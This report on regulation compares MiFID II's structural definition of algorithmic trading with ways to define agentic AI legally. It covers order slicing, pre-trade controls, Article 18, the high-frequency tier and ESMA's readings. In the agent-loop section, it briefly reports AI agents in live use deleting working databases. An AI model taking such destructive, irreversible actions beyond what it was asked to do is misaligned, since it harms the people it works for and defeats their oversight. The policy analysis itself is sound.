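# Defining agentic AI by structure: what the EU's algorithmic trading definition can and cannot teach

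## What a structural definition is, and how trading orders and AI agents work

Agentic AI is the common name for AI systems that take actions as well as produce answers. In an AI agent, a model (today nearly always a large language model) chooses a series of actions and carries them out through software tools to pursue a goal that a person has set. It may search a company's files, send an email or make a payment, often without a person confirming each step. A law that imposes duties specific to such systems must say which systems it covers. But Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI.

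Financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem for longer. MiFID II, the EU's 2014 directive on markets in financial instruments, has applied since January 2018 and places special duties on algorithmic trading. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority still keeps the directive's wording in its glossary, which defines *algorithmic trading* as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include an order's timing, price and quantity, and whether to send it at all. The definition applies however simple or sophisticated the strategy is, so it covers both a program that cuts an order into equal pieces on a timer and a neural network that forecasts prices and trades on the forecast.

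A structural definition like this one classifies a system by how it is built or operated, not by how capable it is or what it is for. Could lawmakers define agentic AI the same way, by its loop of actions and the tools it can use?

### What a legal definition does

A legal definition determines when a set of duties applies. For example, Article 17 of MiFID II imposes duties on any investment firm that engages in algorithmic trading. The firm must keep its trading systems resilient, set limits on them, prevent erroneous orders, test and monitor the systems, and plan for their failure. It must also notify its regulator and keep records.

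These requirements generally do not apply to a firm that trades only by hand, but other rules do. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors of EU markets, set out its view in its February 2026 *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. Under the general rules on how firms organise themselves, ESMA still expects manual traders to have some mechanism against erroneous orders, but they do not need the detailed controls in RTS 6, the delegated regulation for firms that trade algorithmically. A firm that trades both ways must apply those controls only to its algorithmic trading.

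Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a definition over-inclusive when it covers cases that do not need regulation, given the law's objective, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that do. In EU law, over-inclusion violates the principle of proportionality, while under-inclusion makes the law ineffective. A single definition can be both. If AI is defined as machines that achieve goals in the world, the definition covers a program that plays board games. It excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car fails to achieve its goal, even though that failure is the reason to regulate it.

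A legal definition of AI agents can also be too broad or too narrow. If it covered every model able to call a tool, it would include a chatbot that looks up the weather. If it covered only systems that act without human approval, it would miss a payment agent whose user clicks "yes" without reading.

### Four kinds of trigger

A law can tie its duties to structure, as MiFID II does with its definition of algorithmic trading, or to capability, purpose or observed behaviour.

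A capability trigger depends on how powerful a system is. Osmond and Jego report that the G7's guiding principles single out "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". The principles are guidance, and a court would find "most advanced" hard to apply, so drafters use measurable stand-ins such as the amount of computation used in training.

A purpose trigger makes duties depend on a system's intended use. The EU's 2024 AI Act, for example, imposes strict obligations on systems meant for certain high-risk uses. ESMA notes that AI-based algorithmic trading is currently not among them, though the list comes up for review each year. MiFID II can therefore cover a trading system because of its structure even though the system's purpose keeps it out of the AI Act's high-risk tier.

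MiFID II also contains a trigger based on observed behaviour. Under Article 17(4), a firm already engaged in algorithmic trading counts as pursuing a market-making strategy when, trading on its own account, it posts firm, simultaneous buy and sell quotes of comparable size and at competitive prices, so that it supplies liquidity regularly and frequently. What the firm calls its strategy does not determine whether it qualifies. A firm that does must sign an agreement with the trading venue (an exchange or similar regulated platform) and keep quoting for a specified share of trading hours. The drawback is that a supervisor cannot apply the trigger to a new system, because there is no record of its conduct yet.

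Schuett sorts triggers slightly differently, by how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do. Schuett's "capabilities" include whether a system can take decisions without human involvement, and whether an assistant can buy products or only remind its user of birthdays. These are yes-or-no facts about what a system is set up to do, and in this report's terms they are closer to structure than to power.

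Schuett grades all three categories of definition as precise, understandable and practicable. None avoids under-inclusion, and only definitions by use avoid over-inclusion. Schuett admits that these gradings are subjective, but they illustrate how a definition can be easy to check and still include too much or too little. To address this, Schuett proposes combining several elements in one definition.

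### The path of a share order

Suppose three funds under one asset manager hold the same share, and their managers decide to sell a total of 200,000 shares. *Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) describes the usual route. The three orders go into an order management system, which combines them into one block. After a compliance check, the block moves to an execution management system. From there, the trading desk can send it to a broker and choose one of the broker's algorithms. People may have made every choice up to this point.

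The algorithm then splits the block, known as the parent order, into child orders and sets the time, size and price of each. ESMA lists this automated slicing among the activities that count as algorithmic trading under MiFID II. A simple router, which only forwards an order to a venue, does not count, but a smart order router does if it determines anything about the order besides the venue. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not count either, if the execution that follows is not algorithmic.

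Algorithms slice orders into too many pieces for a person to approve each one. Beason and Wahal's data come from one large provider of such algorithms, with 961 clients between 2012 and 2016. About 2.3 million parent orders produced 300 million child submissions, or about 130 for each parent.

Each child order must pass automatic checks before it reaches a venue. RTS 6, in full the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires these pre-trade controls:

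- price collars, which block orders outside set price limits
- ceilings on the value and the volume of an order
- a limit on the number of messages that a firm sends to the order book
- a throttle that disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions.

ESMA expects firms to apply the value and volume limits to both the parent order and its child orders, and to keep a running total. Otherwise an algorithm caught in a loop could sell the 200,000 shares several times over in pieces that each look harmless. The futures industry's trade association, FIA, recommends in *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) that the trader, the broker and the exchange also each run their own check on maximum order size. When the child order meets a buyer at the venue, the algorithm receives a report of the sale (a fill), which it can use with fresh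 market prices to set the next child order.

A person can step in at several places along this route. Many firms have a trader authorise orders before release. It is tempting to think that this sign-off makes the trading manual, but ESMA rejects the argument: the computer has already determined parameters of the order, and the trader's consent does not undo that. (The briefing is a non-binding tool for supervisors, so a court could disagree.)

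Later in the process, a "soft block" warns the trader that an order is close to a limit, and the trader may override it. The trader cannot lift a "hard block", but under RTS 6 the firm may release a blocked order in exceptional cases, once the risk management function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. When the throttle trips, a staff member has to switch the system back on. The trader in charge and an independent risk function monitor the activity live, with alerts due within five seconds of an event. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. FIA regards such a kill switch as a last resort for when other controls have failed.

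### One task through the agent loop

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to find a supplier's overdue invoice and pay it. The agent consists of a model and ordinary software, called the scaffold, that runs the model in a loop, supplies the tools and enforces permissions. The scaffold sends the model the employee's request, standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model returns text in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs, such as the mailbox search tool and the supplier's name.

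That output is a tool call, and by itself it changes nothing. The scaffold has to read it, check that the agent has permission, and run the search. It then adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. Now that the input includes the invoice, the model outputs a call to check the ledger, which shows that the bill is unpaid. Next, the model outputs a call to the payment tool with a payee, an amount and a date. The scaffold passes this to the bank and adds the bank's confirmation to the model's input. The final output is a message to the employee with no tool call, so the loop ends.

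In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorts tools by their direct effect. Perception tools, such as the mailbox search, read data; reasoning tools analyse it; and action tools, such as the payment tool, change something outside the system. In Stein's account, an agent with only reasoning tools can mislead its user but cannot itself act on the world.

The tool list therefore limits what an agent can do, though some tools allow much more than others. ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a general web browser if it has the login details, or by running code if it has the access credentials. If the list includes a browser, a regulator who reads it doesn't learn much about which accounts the agent can reach.

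People can intervene in an agent's work at points similar to those in trading. Before the task starts, whoever configures the scaffold decides which tools to grant and may cap the size of a payment, much as a pre-trade control caps an order. During the run, the scaffold may require someone to confirm an action before executing it, and the user may be able to stop the loop. Afterwards, a person can read the log, but this can't undo an irreversible action. Stein mentions agents in live use that deleted working databases.

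An agent's settings determine whether it has an approval step at all. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has default permissions and a mode that skips them, so the same model with the same tools can run under close supervision or almost none. Stein concludes that an agent's autonomy comes from its configuration and cannot be inferred from its tools.

Osmond and Jego treat autonomy as binary. A system becomes autonomous when it moves from producing a single model output to running in a continuous loop with tools. This is compatible with the view that autonomy is a matter of degree if the two positions answer separate questions, namely whether a system has a loop and how many turns the loop runs before a person looks. A drafter has to choose which of these to write into law, and could follow MiFID II to avoid counting human interventions. If ESMA's reasoning applied to AI agents, the invoice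 agent would stay in scope even though the employee clicks "approve", because the model's output had already fixed the payee, the amount and the date.

Responsibility is harder to assign for AI agents than for trading algorithms. According to ESMA, a firm that buys its trading algorithm from a vendor remains fully responsible under MiFID II. But an agent may combine one company's model with another's scaffold and a third's tools. Osmond and Jego describe a business that takes a freely downloadable model, wraps it in a loop and connects it to a live database. That business has turned the model into an agent, although it did not train the model.

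### The attraction of the analogy

In both cases an official could apply the test without judging how clever the system is. For the share order, the official would ask which software set the quantity and the time. RTS 6 already requires firms to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for every order sent to a venue. For the agent, the official would examine the scaffold's code, tool list, permission settings and log of tool calls. This fits the proposal in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) that each element of a legal definition should correspond to something authorities can observe or document.

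A structural definition also avoids a mismatch that Osmond and Jego find in definitions based on capability. In their sense of the word, a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older model that runs in a loop and has permission to alter a database has a good deal. A structural definition may also age better. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, as ESMA points out, but the algorithmic trading definition still covers firms that now generate trading signals with reinforcement learning or generative AI, because an algorithm still sets the parameters of their orders.

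## What the MiFID II text says, clause by clause

EU lawmakers deliberately made the definition this broad after more than three years of consultation and debate about what made computer trading dangerous.

### How automation became the trigger

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. That December the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, consulted on revising the original MiFID, in force since 2007. The consultation (European Commission, 2010) suggested an openly broad definition of automated trading, which would cover any trading in which computer algorithms determine "any or all aspects of the execution of the trade". High-frequency trading would be a subcategory.

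The consultation paper notes that the crash's trigger did not appear to relate directly to high-frequency trading. Ten months later, the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2011) drew on an analysis by US regulators, who held that high-frequency firms may not have caused the crash but greatly amplified it by how and how fast they reacted. The amount these firms traded also gave the Commission a simpler reason to act. EU supervisors estimated that they accounted for 13% to 40% of share trading in the EU.

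One reason the law's trigger is automation rather than strategy is that the dangers the Commission had in mind come from the automation itself. An algorithm may malfunction or overreact to a market event, or many algorithms together may send more orders than a venue's systems can handle. These risks exist whether an algorithm is making markets or selling shares for a pension fund. The recitals of MiFID II (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) repeat these risks and add duplicate and erroneous orders.

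The EU's market abuse rules already covered abusive strategies. The Commission pointed out that these rules apply to all forms of trading, and that practices such as spoofing, in which a trader places orders to mislead others about supply or demand, could breach them. A person can also spoof by hand, so the definition of algorithmic trading did not need to single out abusive strategies.

Strategy would also have been a poor way to identify high-frequency traders, because a definition based on their strategies would have included people who pursue the same ones by hand. In the Commission's view, high-frequency trading is "typically not a strategy in itself" but a use of advanced technology to carry out traditional strategies. The recitals repeat the point, with market making and arbitrage as examples. In a 2010 footnote, the Commission did describe high-frequency trading partly by strategy,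 listing sophisticated technology, high volumes, very short time horizons and, usually, market making or arbitrage. The final definition does not require sophistication or a particular strategy.

The Trade, a trade publication, called the 2010 wording extremely broad and was surprised that the Commission drew no line between electronic market makers and firms that trade on statistical patterns. The firms most affected were happier with the definition that the Commission formally proposed in October 2011. FIA EPTA, an association of firms that trade with their own money, called it appropriate in its *MiFID Position Paper* (2012). Its *MiFID Position Paper* (2013) added that the definition was sufficient, with no need for a separate definition of high-frequency trading. A separate definition would have made it easier to single these firms out for extra duties, which eventually happened.

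The Commission also compared controls on how firms and venues organise themselves with direct limits on what high-frequency traders may do, such as a minimum resting time before they can cancel an order. It found that the direct limits could damage liquidity, be easy to circumvent or affect other forms of trading indiscriminately. It judged that the drawbacks of a minimum resting time would outweigh its benefits, but it favoured a cap on the ratio of orders to completed trades. The organisational controls would cost little because they mostly wrote existing practice into law.

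The 2011 draft shows how attaching a narrow duty to a broad definition can cause problems. Foresight's *Market-making obligations and algorithmic trading systems* (2011), a review for the UK government, describes a draft Article 17(3) that would have obliged certain algorithmic systems to keep posting competitive prices whatever the market conditions. That makes sense for a market maker, but not for a program used only to sell a pension fund's shares. The final Article 17(3) applies only to firms that pursue a market-making strategy. MiFID II therefore uses strategy to decide who has this one duty, but not to define algorithmic trading.

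Germany passed its own high-frequency trading law in 2013, before the EU had finished MiFID II. *High frequency and algorithmic trading obligations* (2014), a briefing by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, describes intense political debate over the Commission's proposals. The European Parliament and the Council adopted MiFID II in 2014. It defines both algorithmic trading in general and high-frequency trading.

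### The definition in Article 4(1)(39)

In the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's legal database, trading in shares, bonds or other financial instruments is algorithmic when a computer algorithm "automatically determines individual parameters of orders". The directive does not define "computer algorithm" or require the algorithm to be complex.

The definition then gives examples of order parameters, each of which is easy to picture in a program:

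- whether to initiate the order, as when a program sells a share because its price has fallen below a set level
- the timing, as when a person fixes everything else and the program picks the moment of release
- the price, as when a program keeps a bid one cent below the best offer
- the quantity, as when a program decides how much of a large order to show the market
- how to manage the order after submission, as when a program cancels or reprices an order that nobody has filled.

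The words "such as" introduce these examples, so the list is open. The algorithm also doesn't have to determine all of them, because the text refers to "individual" parameters. If a person chooses the share, direction, quantity and price, and software chooses the time, the trading is still algorithmic.

The final wording is also broader than the 2010 version, which dealt only with aspects of execution, such as timing, quantity and price. On a narrow reading, the 2010 version would have covered software that carries out a decision to trade but not software that makes the decision. The lawmakers extended the definition to include deciding whether to initiate an order and how to manage it afterwards.

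The determination must also happen "with limited or no human intervention". The FCA's glossary lists this as a separate condition, in addition to the one about parameters. It could have become the weak point of the definition, because the directive does not define "limited" by, for example, a number of approvals or an interval between them. A firm whose traders watch the screen all day and adjust the settings every few minutes could have argued that their intervention was substantial.

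Finally, the definition excludes four kinds of system:

- systems used only to route orders to one or more trading venues
- systems that process orders without determining any trading parameter
- systems that confirm orders
- systems that handle executed transactions after the trade.

These exclusions mostly follow from the main clause, because software that settles a completed trade does not determine any feature of an order. Routing is the exception, because the choice of venue could easily count as such a feature. Without the exclusion, a program that merely forwards orders to the cheapest exchange might be in scope. Smart order routers remain in scope because the exclusion applies to systems used "only" for routing.

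### Article 18: one automated stage is enough

The European Commission clarified what "limited" human intervention means in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017), which it adopted in April 2016. Under Article 18, a system counts as having no or limited human intervention if it takes decisions automatically at even one stage of "initiating, generating, routing or executing orders or quotes". This applies to any process that generates orders or quotes or optimises their execution.

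In the sale of 200,000 shares from the previous section, the trader intervened by choosing the algorithm and releasing the order, perhaps after an hour's thought. Human intervention is still limited under Article 18, and the trading is therefore algorithmic, because the computer makes decisions when it generates and executes the pieces. Human involvement at another stage doesn't change that.

Under Article 18, an official therefore only has to find a stage at which the computer made a decision. The official does not have to measure human involvement, such as how attentive the trader was or how often the trader stepped in.

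Article 18's list of stages includes routing, although the directive excludes systems used only for routing. A delegated regulation cannot override the directive it supplements, so the sensible reading is that pure routers remain outside the definition and that routing decisions matter when the system does something else as well.

The other difficulty is the closing phrase, under which the automated system decides "according to pre-determined parameters". In the directive, parameters are what the computer determines, such as the price of an order, but in Article 18 they are what someone has determined beforehand, such as an instruction to sell one tenth of the block every five minutes. A fixed rule like this fits the phrase easily. Software that works out its own approach as it goes fits less obviously, and whether a language model that trades follows pre-determined parameters is an open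 question, discussed later in this report.

Even if the answer is no, such a system would not necessarily be out of scope. Article 18 describes when human intervention counts as limited, but it does not say that intervention is limited only then. A system that acted without pre-determined parameters and with nobody involved would still seem to meet the plain words of Article 4(1)(39). A court might confine that definition to the cases Article 18 describes, but the directive's wording does not require it.

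If the wording became a problem, the Commission could address it without reopening the directive, because Article 4(2) empowers it to specify technical elements of the definitions and adjust them to market and technological developments. The stable part of the definition is therefore in the directive, which is hard to change, while details such as those in Article 18 are in a regulation that the Commission can amend more quickly.

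### The high-frequency tier

Article 4(1)(40) defines a subset of algorithmic trading, the "high-frequency algorithmic trading technique". A technique must have three characteristics to qualify.

A high-frequency algorithmic trading technique must use infrastructure intended to minimise latency, the delay between sending a message and its arrival. The infrastructure must include at least one of co-location (placing the firm's server in the venue's own data centre), proximity hosting (placing it nearby) or high-speed direct electronic access, in which a client sends orders straight to the venue under a member's trading code. Under Article 20 of the delegated regulation, a person who cannot exercise discretion over the exact fraction of a second at which an order enters the market and how long it lasts within that timeframe does not have direct electronic access.

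The system must also determine the initiation, generation, routing or execution of orders without human intervention for individual trades or orders. This is stricter than the general definition of algorithmic trading, which allows "limited" intervention. A firm whose trader really decides on each order falls outside the high-frequency tier but is still engaged in algorithmic trading.

The last characteristic is a high rate of messages within the day, where a message is an order, a quote or a cancellation. Under Article 19 of the delegated regulation, the rate is high if the firm sends an average of at least 2 messages per second in any single instrument traded on a venue, or at least 4 per second across all instruments traded on that venue.

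Messages count only if the instrument has a liquid market and the firm is either dealing on its own account or has structured its technique to avoid doing so. Messages sent as part of a market-making strategy also count, but a firm that provides direct electronic access excludes its clients' messages. A broker's algorithm for splitting up client orders therefore does not normally enter the high-frequency tier, however fast it runs.

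ESMA's *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2019) explains how to do the calculation. The firm works out the rate for each instrument over that instrument's own trading hours, and then adds up the rates for the venue. Suppose that a venue is open for 8.5 hours, or 30,600 seconds, and that a firm trades three liquid shares there with its own money:

| Share | Average messages per day | Messages per second |
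|---|---|---|
| A | 45,900 | 1.5 |
| B | 39,780 | 1.3 |
| C | 42,840 | 1.4 |
| All three | 128,520 | 4.2 |

No share reaches 2 messages per second, which would take 61,200 messages a day. But the total of 4.2 messages per second is above the threshold of 4, so the firm has a high message rate. If it also uses co-location and nobody intervenes in individual orders, it is a high-frequency trader. In addition to its own count, the firm can request estimates from venues, which must provide them two weeks after the end of each month and take into account all messages from the preceding 12 months.

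The example also shows the weaknesses of a numerical limit. If the firm sent 9,180 fewer messages a day, its rate would fall to 3.9 and it would leave the tier, although its trading would hardly have changed. It could also leave the tier by moving share C to another venue, because the limit of 4 applies to each venue separately. And because the rate is an average, it can stay low even when a firm sends messages in intense bursts. A firm that sent 100 messages per second in one share for five minutes every day, and nothing for the rest of the day, would average just under 1, even though it would strain the venue's systems during those five minutes.

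These gaps matter less because a firm that drops out of the high-frequency tier is usually still an algorithmic trader, so it keeps the ordinary duties and loses only the additional ones. The uncertain, numerical test applies only to the upper tier, and a simpler test applies to the main one, which limits what a firm can gain by gaming the numbers.

High-frequency trading firms have two additional duties, authorisation and record-keeping. Firms that deal only with their own money can often operate without a licence under MiFID II, but not if they use a high-frequency technique. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2011)656* (2011), a copy of the Commission's summary of its proposal, includes bringing all entities engaged in high-frequency trading into MiFID among the aims. High-frequency firms must also keep accurate, time-sequenced records of every order, including cancellations,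 for five years. Each record must identify the person or algorithm within the firm responsible for the investment decision.

### The duties that follow

Article 17 of the directive, in *Authorisation and operating conditions for investment firms*, sets duties for all algorithmic traders, including the slowest, and RTS 6 sets them out in more detail. First, a firm must tell both its home regulator and the regulator of the venue where it trades as a member that it engages in algorithmic trading. The home regulator may then require, regularly or on a particular occasion, that the firm describe its strategies, trading limits, main controls and tests.

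Under the 2010 consultation's proposal, firms would have had to notify regulators of each algorithm they used and explain its design, purpose and functioning. Under the lighter final version, the regulator learns which firms trade by algorithm and asks for details when it needs them. This approach also depends less on anyone being able to explain an algorithm fully in advance.

RTS 6 requires a firm to test an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. The firm's methods must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in an unintended manner, complies with the rules, keeps working in stressed markets, and can be switched off where necessary. The firm must run these tests separately from its live systems. It must also check that the algorithm communicates correctly with the trading venue, for example that it processes the venue's data properly. A person designated by senior management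 must authorise the deployment.

Before releasing the algorithm, the firm must also set limits on the number of instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions and the number of venues. For every material change to the software, it must record when the change happened, who made it, who approved it and what it was. If the firm buys its software, it needs enough knowledge and documentation to meet these duties itself.

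Once the algorithm is running, the firm must apply the pre-trade controls, live monitoring and kill switch described in the previous section. RTS 6 also requires an automated surveillance system that looks for market manipulation across all the firm's trading. The system must be able to replay past orders and transactions, and to produce usable alerts by the start of the next trading day. The firm must also compare its own trading logs with the records of venues, brokers and others, so that a fault in its systems does not hide its true position. Venues must be able to tell algorithmic orders from others, and the recitals call for a flag on every order that an algorithm generates, so that regulators can trace the order to a particular algorithm and reconstruct the strategy.

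The firm must assess itself once a year. Its risk management function writes a validation report on the algorithms, the controls and the plans for handling failures. Internal audit, where the firm has one, reviews the report, and senior management approves it. The assessment includes stress tests at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

### Where sophistication comes back

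The definition applies regardless of how sophisticated a system is, but sophistication affects a firm's duties. RTS 6 repeatedly requires firms to consider the "nature, scale and complexity" of their business, for instance when they organise their governance, train staff, design surveillance and plan for disruption. An annex lists 35 criteria for the annual self-assessment.

This annex contains much of what the drafters kept out of the definition. Under "nature", a firm must consider its types of strategy, such as market making or arbitrage, and how sensitive they are to latency. "Scale" includes the number of algorithms running in parallel and the number of orders. "Complexity" covers how the firm has coded its algorithms, the inputs they rely on, their dependence on one another and the exceptions to their rules. A firm with one timer-based slicer can therefore justify much simpler arrangements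 than a firm with fifty interacting models.

However, the requirements for pre-trade controls, the kill switch and alerts within five seconds do not contain this qualification. It makes sense that the most basic protections do not depend on complexity, because a simple algorithm can send an order for ten times the intended quantity as easily as a complex one.

MiFID II uses the same test to decide whether trivial and powerful systems are in scope, but it varies how much their operators must do. This answers the common objection that structural definitions treat all systems alike. Deciding how much a firm must do still takes difficult judgement, and the firm makes that judgement first. A regulator can challenge a firm that underrates its own complexity, but only if it knows enough about the firm's systems to notice.

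### Five set-ups classified

The table applies the definition to five ways of trading shares on a venue.

| Set-up | What the computer determines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A timer splits a large order into equal pieces and sends one every minute | Timing and quantity of each piece | In |
| A program forwards a finished order to one of several venues and changes nothing else | Only the venue | Out, as pure routing |
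| An advanced model forecasts prices and advises a trader, who settles every detail of the order and enters it by hand | No parameter of the order | Out |
| The same model produces complete orders, which a trader executes by hand | Whether to trade, price and quantity | Probably in, with lighter testing duties |
| A co-located system quotes one liquid share on the firm's own account, at 3 messages per second, with nobody intervening in individual orders | All parameters | In, and in the high-frequency tier |

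The definition covers the crude timer but can exclude the advanced forecaster, which is the clearest sign that it does not classify systems by capability. Whether that is a fault depends on the law's purpose. The timer can flood a venue with faulty orders in a way that a person typing them cannot. But if the forecaster gives a hundred traders the same bad advice, the definition does not cover the harm.

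The fourth set-up is the hardest to classify. RTS 6 distinguishes algorithms that decide what to buy or sell from algorithms that execute the decision. It exempts the first kind from most of the testing rules when its orders are "only to be executed by non-automated means and with human intervention". Such an exemption would be pointless if these algorithms were outside the definition, so the drafters must have thought at least some of them were inside it. ESMA's 2026 view that a trader's sign-off does not make trading manual also supports this reading.

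The third and fourth set-ups may use identical software and screens. They differ only in whether the trader works out the order or copies it from the screen, and a supervisor can't tell which from the software's design. The supervisor would have to compare the model's output with the orders the trader entered. If the prices and quantities match day after day, the computer is probably determining them, whatever the firm calls the arrangement.

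## How regulators have read the definition, and what other countries chose

Firms began asking ESMA about the limits of the definition before MiFID II started to apply. ESMA cannot change the directive, but it can answer questions, advise the Commission on reforms and guide the national authorities that supervise firms. It did all three between 2021 and 2026, and on most points it read the definition broadly. Two US regulators proposed broad definitions and later withdrew them. India chose tests that the MiFID II definition does not use.

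### The 2021 review: which markets and which firms

The directive required the Commission to report on the effects of the algorithmic trading rules by March 2020, after consulting ESMA. Brexit and the pandemic delayed the work, and ESMA published its *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021) in September 2021, after a consultation that opened in December 2020. The vast majority of respondents thought the framework was working, and ESMA decided not to propose a substantial revision. Some respondents asked for rules better matched to an algorithm's sophistication and potential impact, but ESMA proposed no such change to the definition.

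Most of the argument about scope concerned trading away from exchanges. Article 17 refers several times to firms that trade algorithmically "on trading venues", so ESMA had told firms early on that the article's duties did not cover electronic trading elsewhere. By 2021 ESMA had doubts, mainly because of systematic internalisers, which are investment firms that regularly fill clients' orders from their own books instead of sending them to an exchange. An internaliser may use an algorithm to set the prices it streams to clients, and ESMA worried that faulty quotes could cause confusion and chain reactions in the wider market.

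Respondents' views largely matched their commercial interests. The firms that opposed an extension were mainly internalisers. They argued that a bad quote endangers only the firm that publishes it, and that the typical dangers of algorithmic trading on a venue, such as overloaded systems, do not arise for internalisers. Trading venues, which compete with internalisers, were among those who wanted the rules to cover any firm with automated off-venue trading. Under ESMA's compromise, internalisers that use algorithmic techniques would notify their regulator and would probably need governance arrangements, controlled deployment of algorithms and a kill switch. ESMA thought extending these duties to every firm that trades off-venue would be disproportionate.

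The parties to this dispute agreed that an algorithm was setting the price but disagreed about whether this was dangerous away from a shared venue. The MiFID II test works partly because its drafters had one setting in mind, whereas a definition of agentic AI would have to cover software that acts in many settings.

The second dispute was over clients with direct electronic access, who send orders to a venue under a member's trading code. ESMA reasoned in its consultation that algorithmic trading concerns the technology behind an order, while direct electronic access concerns the channel, so a firm can be using both. It suggested that the algorithmic trading rules should bind these clients whether or not they were authorised investment firms. Most respondents seemed to agree, though ESMA found some of their comments hard to reconcile. ESMA eventually dropped the suggestion because the member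 that provides the access must already monitor its clients' orders and apply risk controls to them. Two firms running identical software could therefore have different duties if only one is an authorised investment firm.

ESMA also asked whether a fixed message rate was still a sensible way to identify high-frequency traders when everyone was getting faster. About half of the respondents were broadly satisfied, and the others disagreed about what to change. Many wanted the high-frequency category to capture fewer firms, for example by referring to a trading strategy and excluding market makers. A couple wanted it to count trading for clients too, arguing that the technology is just as risky when it trades for somebody else. Some suggested that regulators recalibrate the thresholds regularly, but others objected that firms could not plan around thresholds that kept changing. ESMA left the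 definition and the thresholds unchanged.

National regulators told ESMA that they had not authorised any firm solely because it used a high-frequency technique on its own account. ESMA was not surprised, since such a firm would normally be a venue member or have direct electronic access, and would need authorisation for either reason. The authorisation requirement, one of the two extra duties attached to the high-frequency tier, had therefore made no difference to who needed a licence. It might matter more in future, because ESMA also proposed that firms trading only with their own money should no longer need authorisation merely for having direct electronic access.

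The review also indicates how many firms thought the definition covered them. Regulators in 18 countries had received notifications from 246 firms in their home countries. As supervisors of trading venues, they had received 911 notifications, so the average firm traded algorithmically on roughly four venues. On the largest venues, typically 42% to 60% of members had notified, but on some regional exchanges the figure was below 10%. ESMA warned that the number of notifications might not reflect the number of firms trading algorithmically. Members of a small exchange may trade by hand, or they may read the definition more narrowly than their supervisor does.

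### The 2022 answer on slicing and redirecting

Much trading software does a little more than forward an order. In July 2022, ESMA answered a question about whether using products that offer "automated managing of the order" made a firm an algorithmic trader.

ESMA answered yes and gave two examples: slicing an order before execution and automatically redirecting the unexecuted part to another venue. Suppose a trader enters an order to buy 10,000 shares and the software sends it to venue A, where only 6,000 are available. If the software then withdraws the remaining 4,000 and sends them to venue B, it has chosen a venue, which the directive permits a router to do. But it has also determined how to handle an order after submission, which is one of the parameters named in the directive. According to ESMA, a pure router doesn't change any component of the order, including its size.

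A firm that trades through such a product must flag the orders as algorithmic and comply with Article 17 and RTS 6, even if it thinks of the product as a convenience for manual traders. Yet the answer followed from the existing text, because software makers had added functions until their products no longer fitted the routing exclusion.

### Why a trader's approval does not change the result

ESMA and the national supervisors followed up on the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets with a joint exercise in 2024 on how firms used pre-trade controls. They found that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that practices differed and were not always robust. The February 2026 briefing drew on this exercise and other supervisory experience. ESMA announced it as a tool for areas where national supervisors had been diverging.

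ESMA starts from the rule that trading is algorithmic if an algorithm determines any aspect of it beyond routing or post-trade processing. It adds that professional trading without algorithms "can be considered an exception nowadays", and that firms authorised to deal on their own account are most likely engaging in algorithmic trading. The law firm CMS cautions in its commentary on the ESMA briefing that many investment firms that manage money for clients have no direct connection to a trading venue, and that the MiFID II duties concern orders sent to venues. Even so, if ESMA is right, the definition now covers most professional trading, and distinguishing trivial systems from dangerous ones is left almost entirely to the rules on how much each firm must do.

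The briefing's most important passage deals with firms that require a trader to authorise orders before submission. ESMA expects some of these firms to argue that they are not doing algorithmic trading, because a person consents to every order. It replies that this consent "does not negate the fact" that an algorithm has determined parameters of the order. It relies on the exclusion for systems that process orders without determining any trading parameter, and concludes that trading falls outside the definition only if a person determines every parameter. A trader who sets the price and quantity but leaves the timing to software is still covered.

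Article 18 of the Commission's delegated regulation supports the same reading, because a single automated stage is enough to meet its test. A trader who approves a finished order intervenes only after the system has made its decisions in generating that order. Oddly, ESMA doesn't use this argument, and cites Article 18 only afterwards, when it explains what an algorithm is. Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, a copy in a legal database, confirms that the UK has kept the same test in its own law.

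A firm could object that ESMA's reading makes the phrase "limited or no human intervention" redundant. The directive appears to set two conditions, that an algorithm determines a parameter and that it does so with little or no intervention. If intervention is irrelevant once the algorithm has set a parameter, lawmakers could have deleted the second condition without changing what the definition covers. Courts usually assume that words in a statute are there for a reason. A trader might study each proposed order for ten minutes, reject a third of them and telephone the client about the rest. Most people would call that substantial intervention, but ESMA would still treat the orders that go through as algorithmic. The firm could add that Article 18 does not justify this reading, because the Commission may specify a term in the directive but may not abolish it.

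The usual reply is that the phrase concerns how the parameter is set, not how the order leaves the firm. According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's note on the briefing, ESMA's position is that a person may control the process even though the algorithm determined a parameter without human intervention. On this view, the phrase still excludes a case where a program suggests a price of €10.20 and the trader looks at the market and decides on €10.15, because a person has intervened in setting the price. This reply is only partly convincing, because "automatically" in the definition would exclude that case anyway.

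The high-frequency definition gives ESMA better support. It requires that the system act "without human intervention for individual trades or orders". Lawmakers evidently knew how to make a person's involvement in each order decisive, and they did so only for high-frequency trading. A court might still give the general phrase more effect, perhaps by asking whether the trader had a realistic chance to change the order. Supervisors would then have to judge how carefully traders read their screens, and a firm could leave the regime by adding a button that lets traders intervene.

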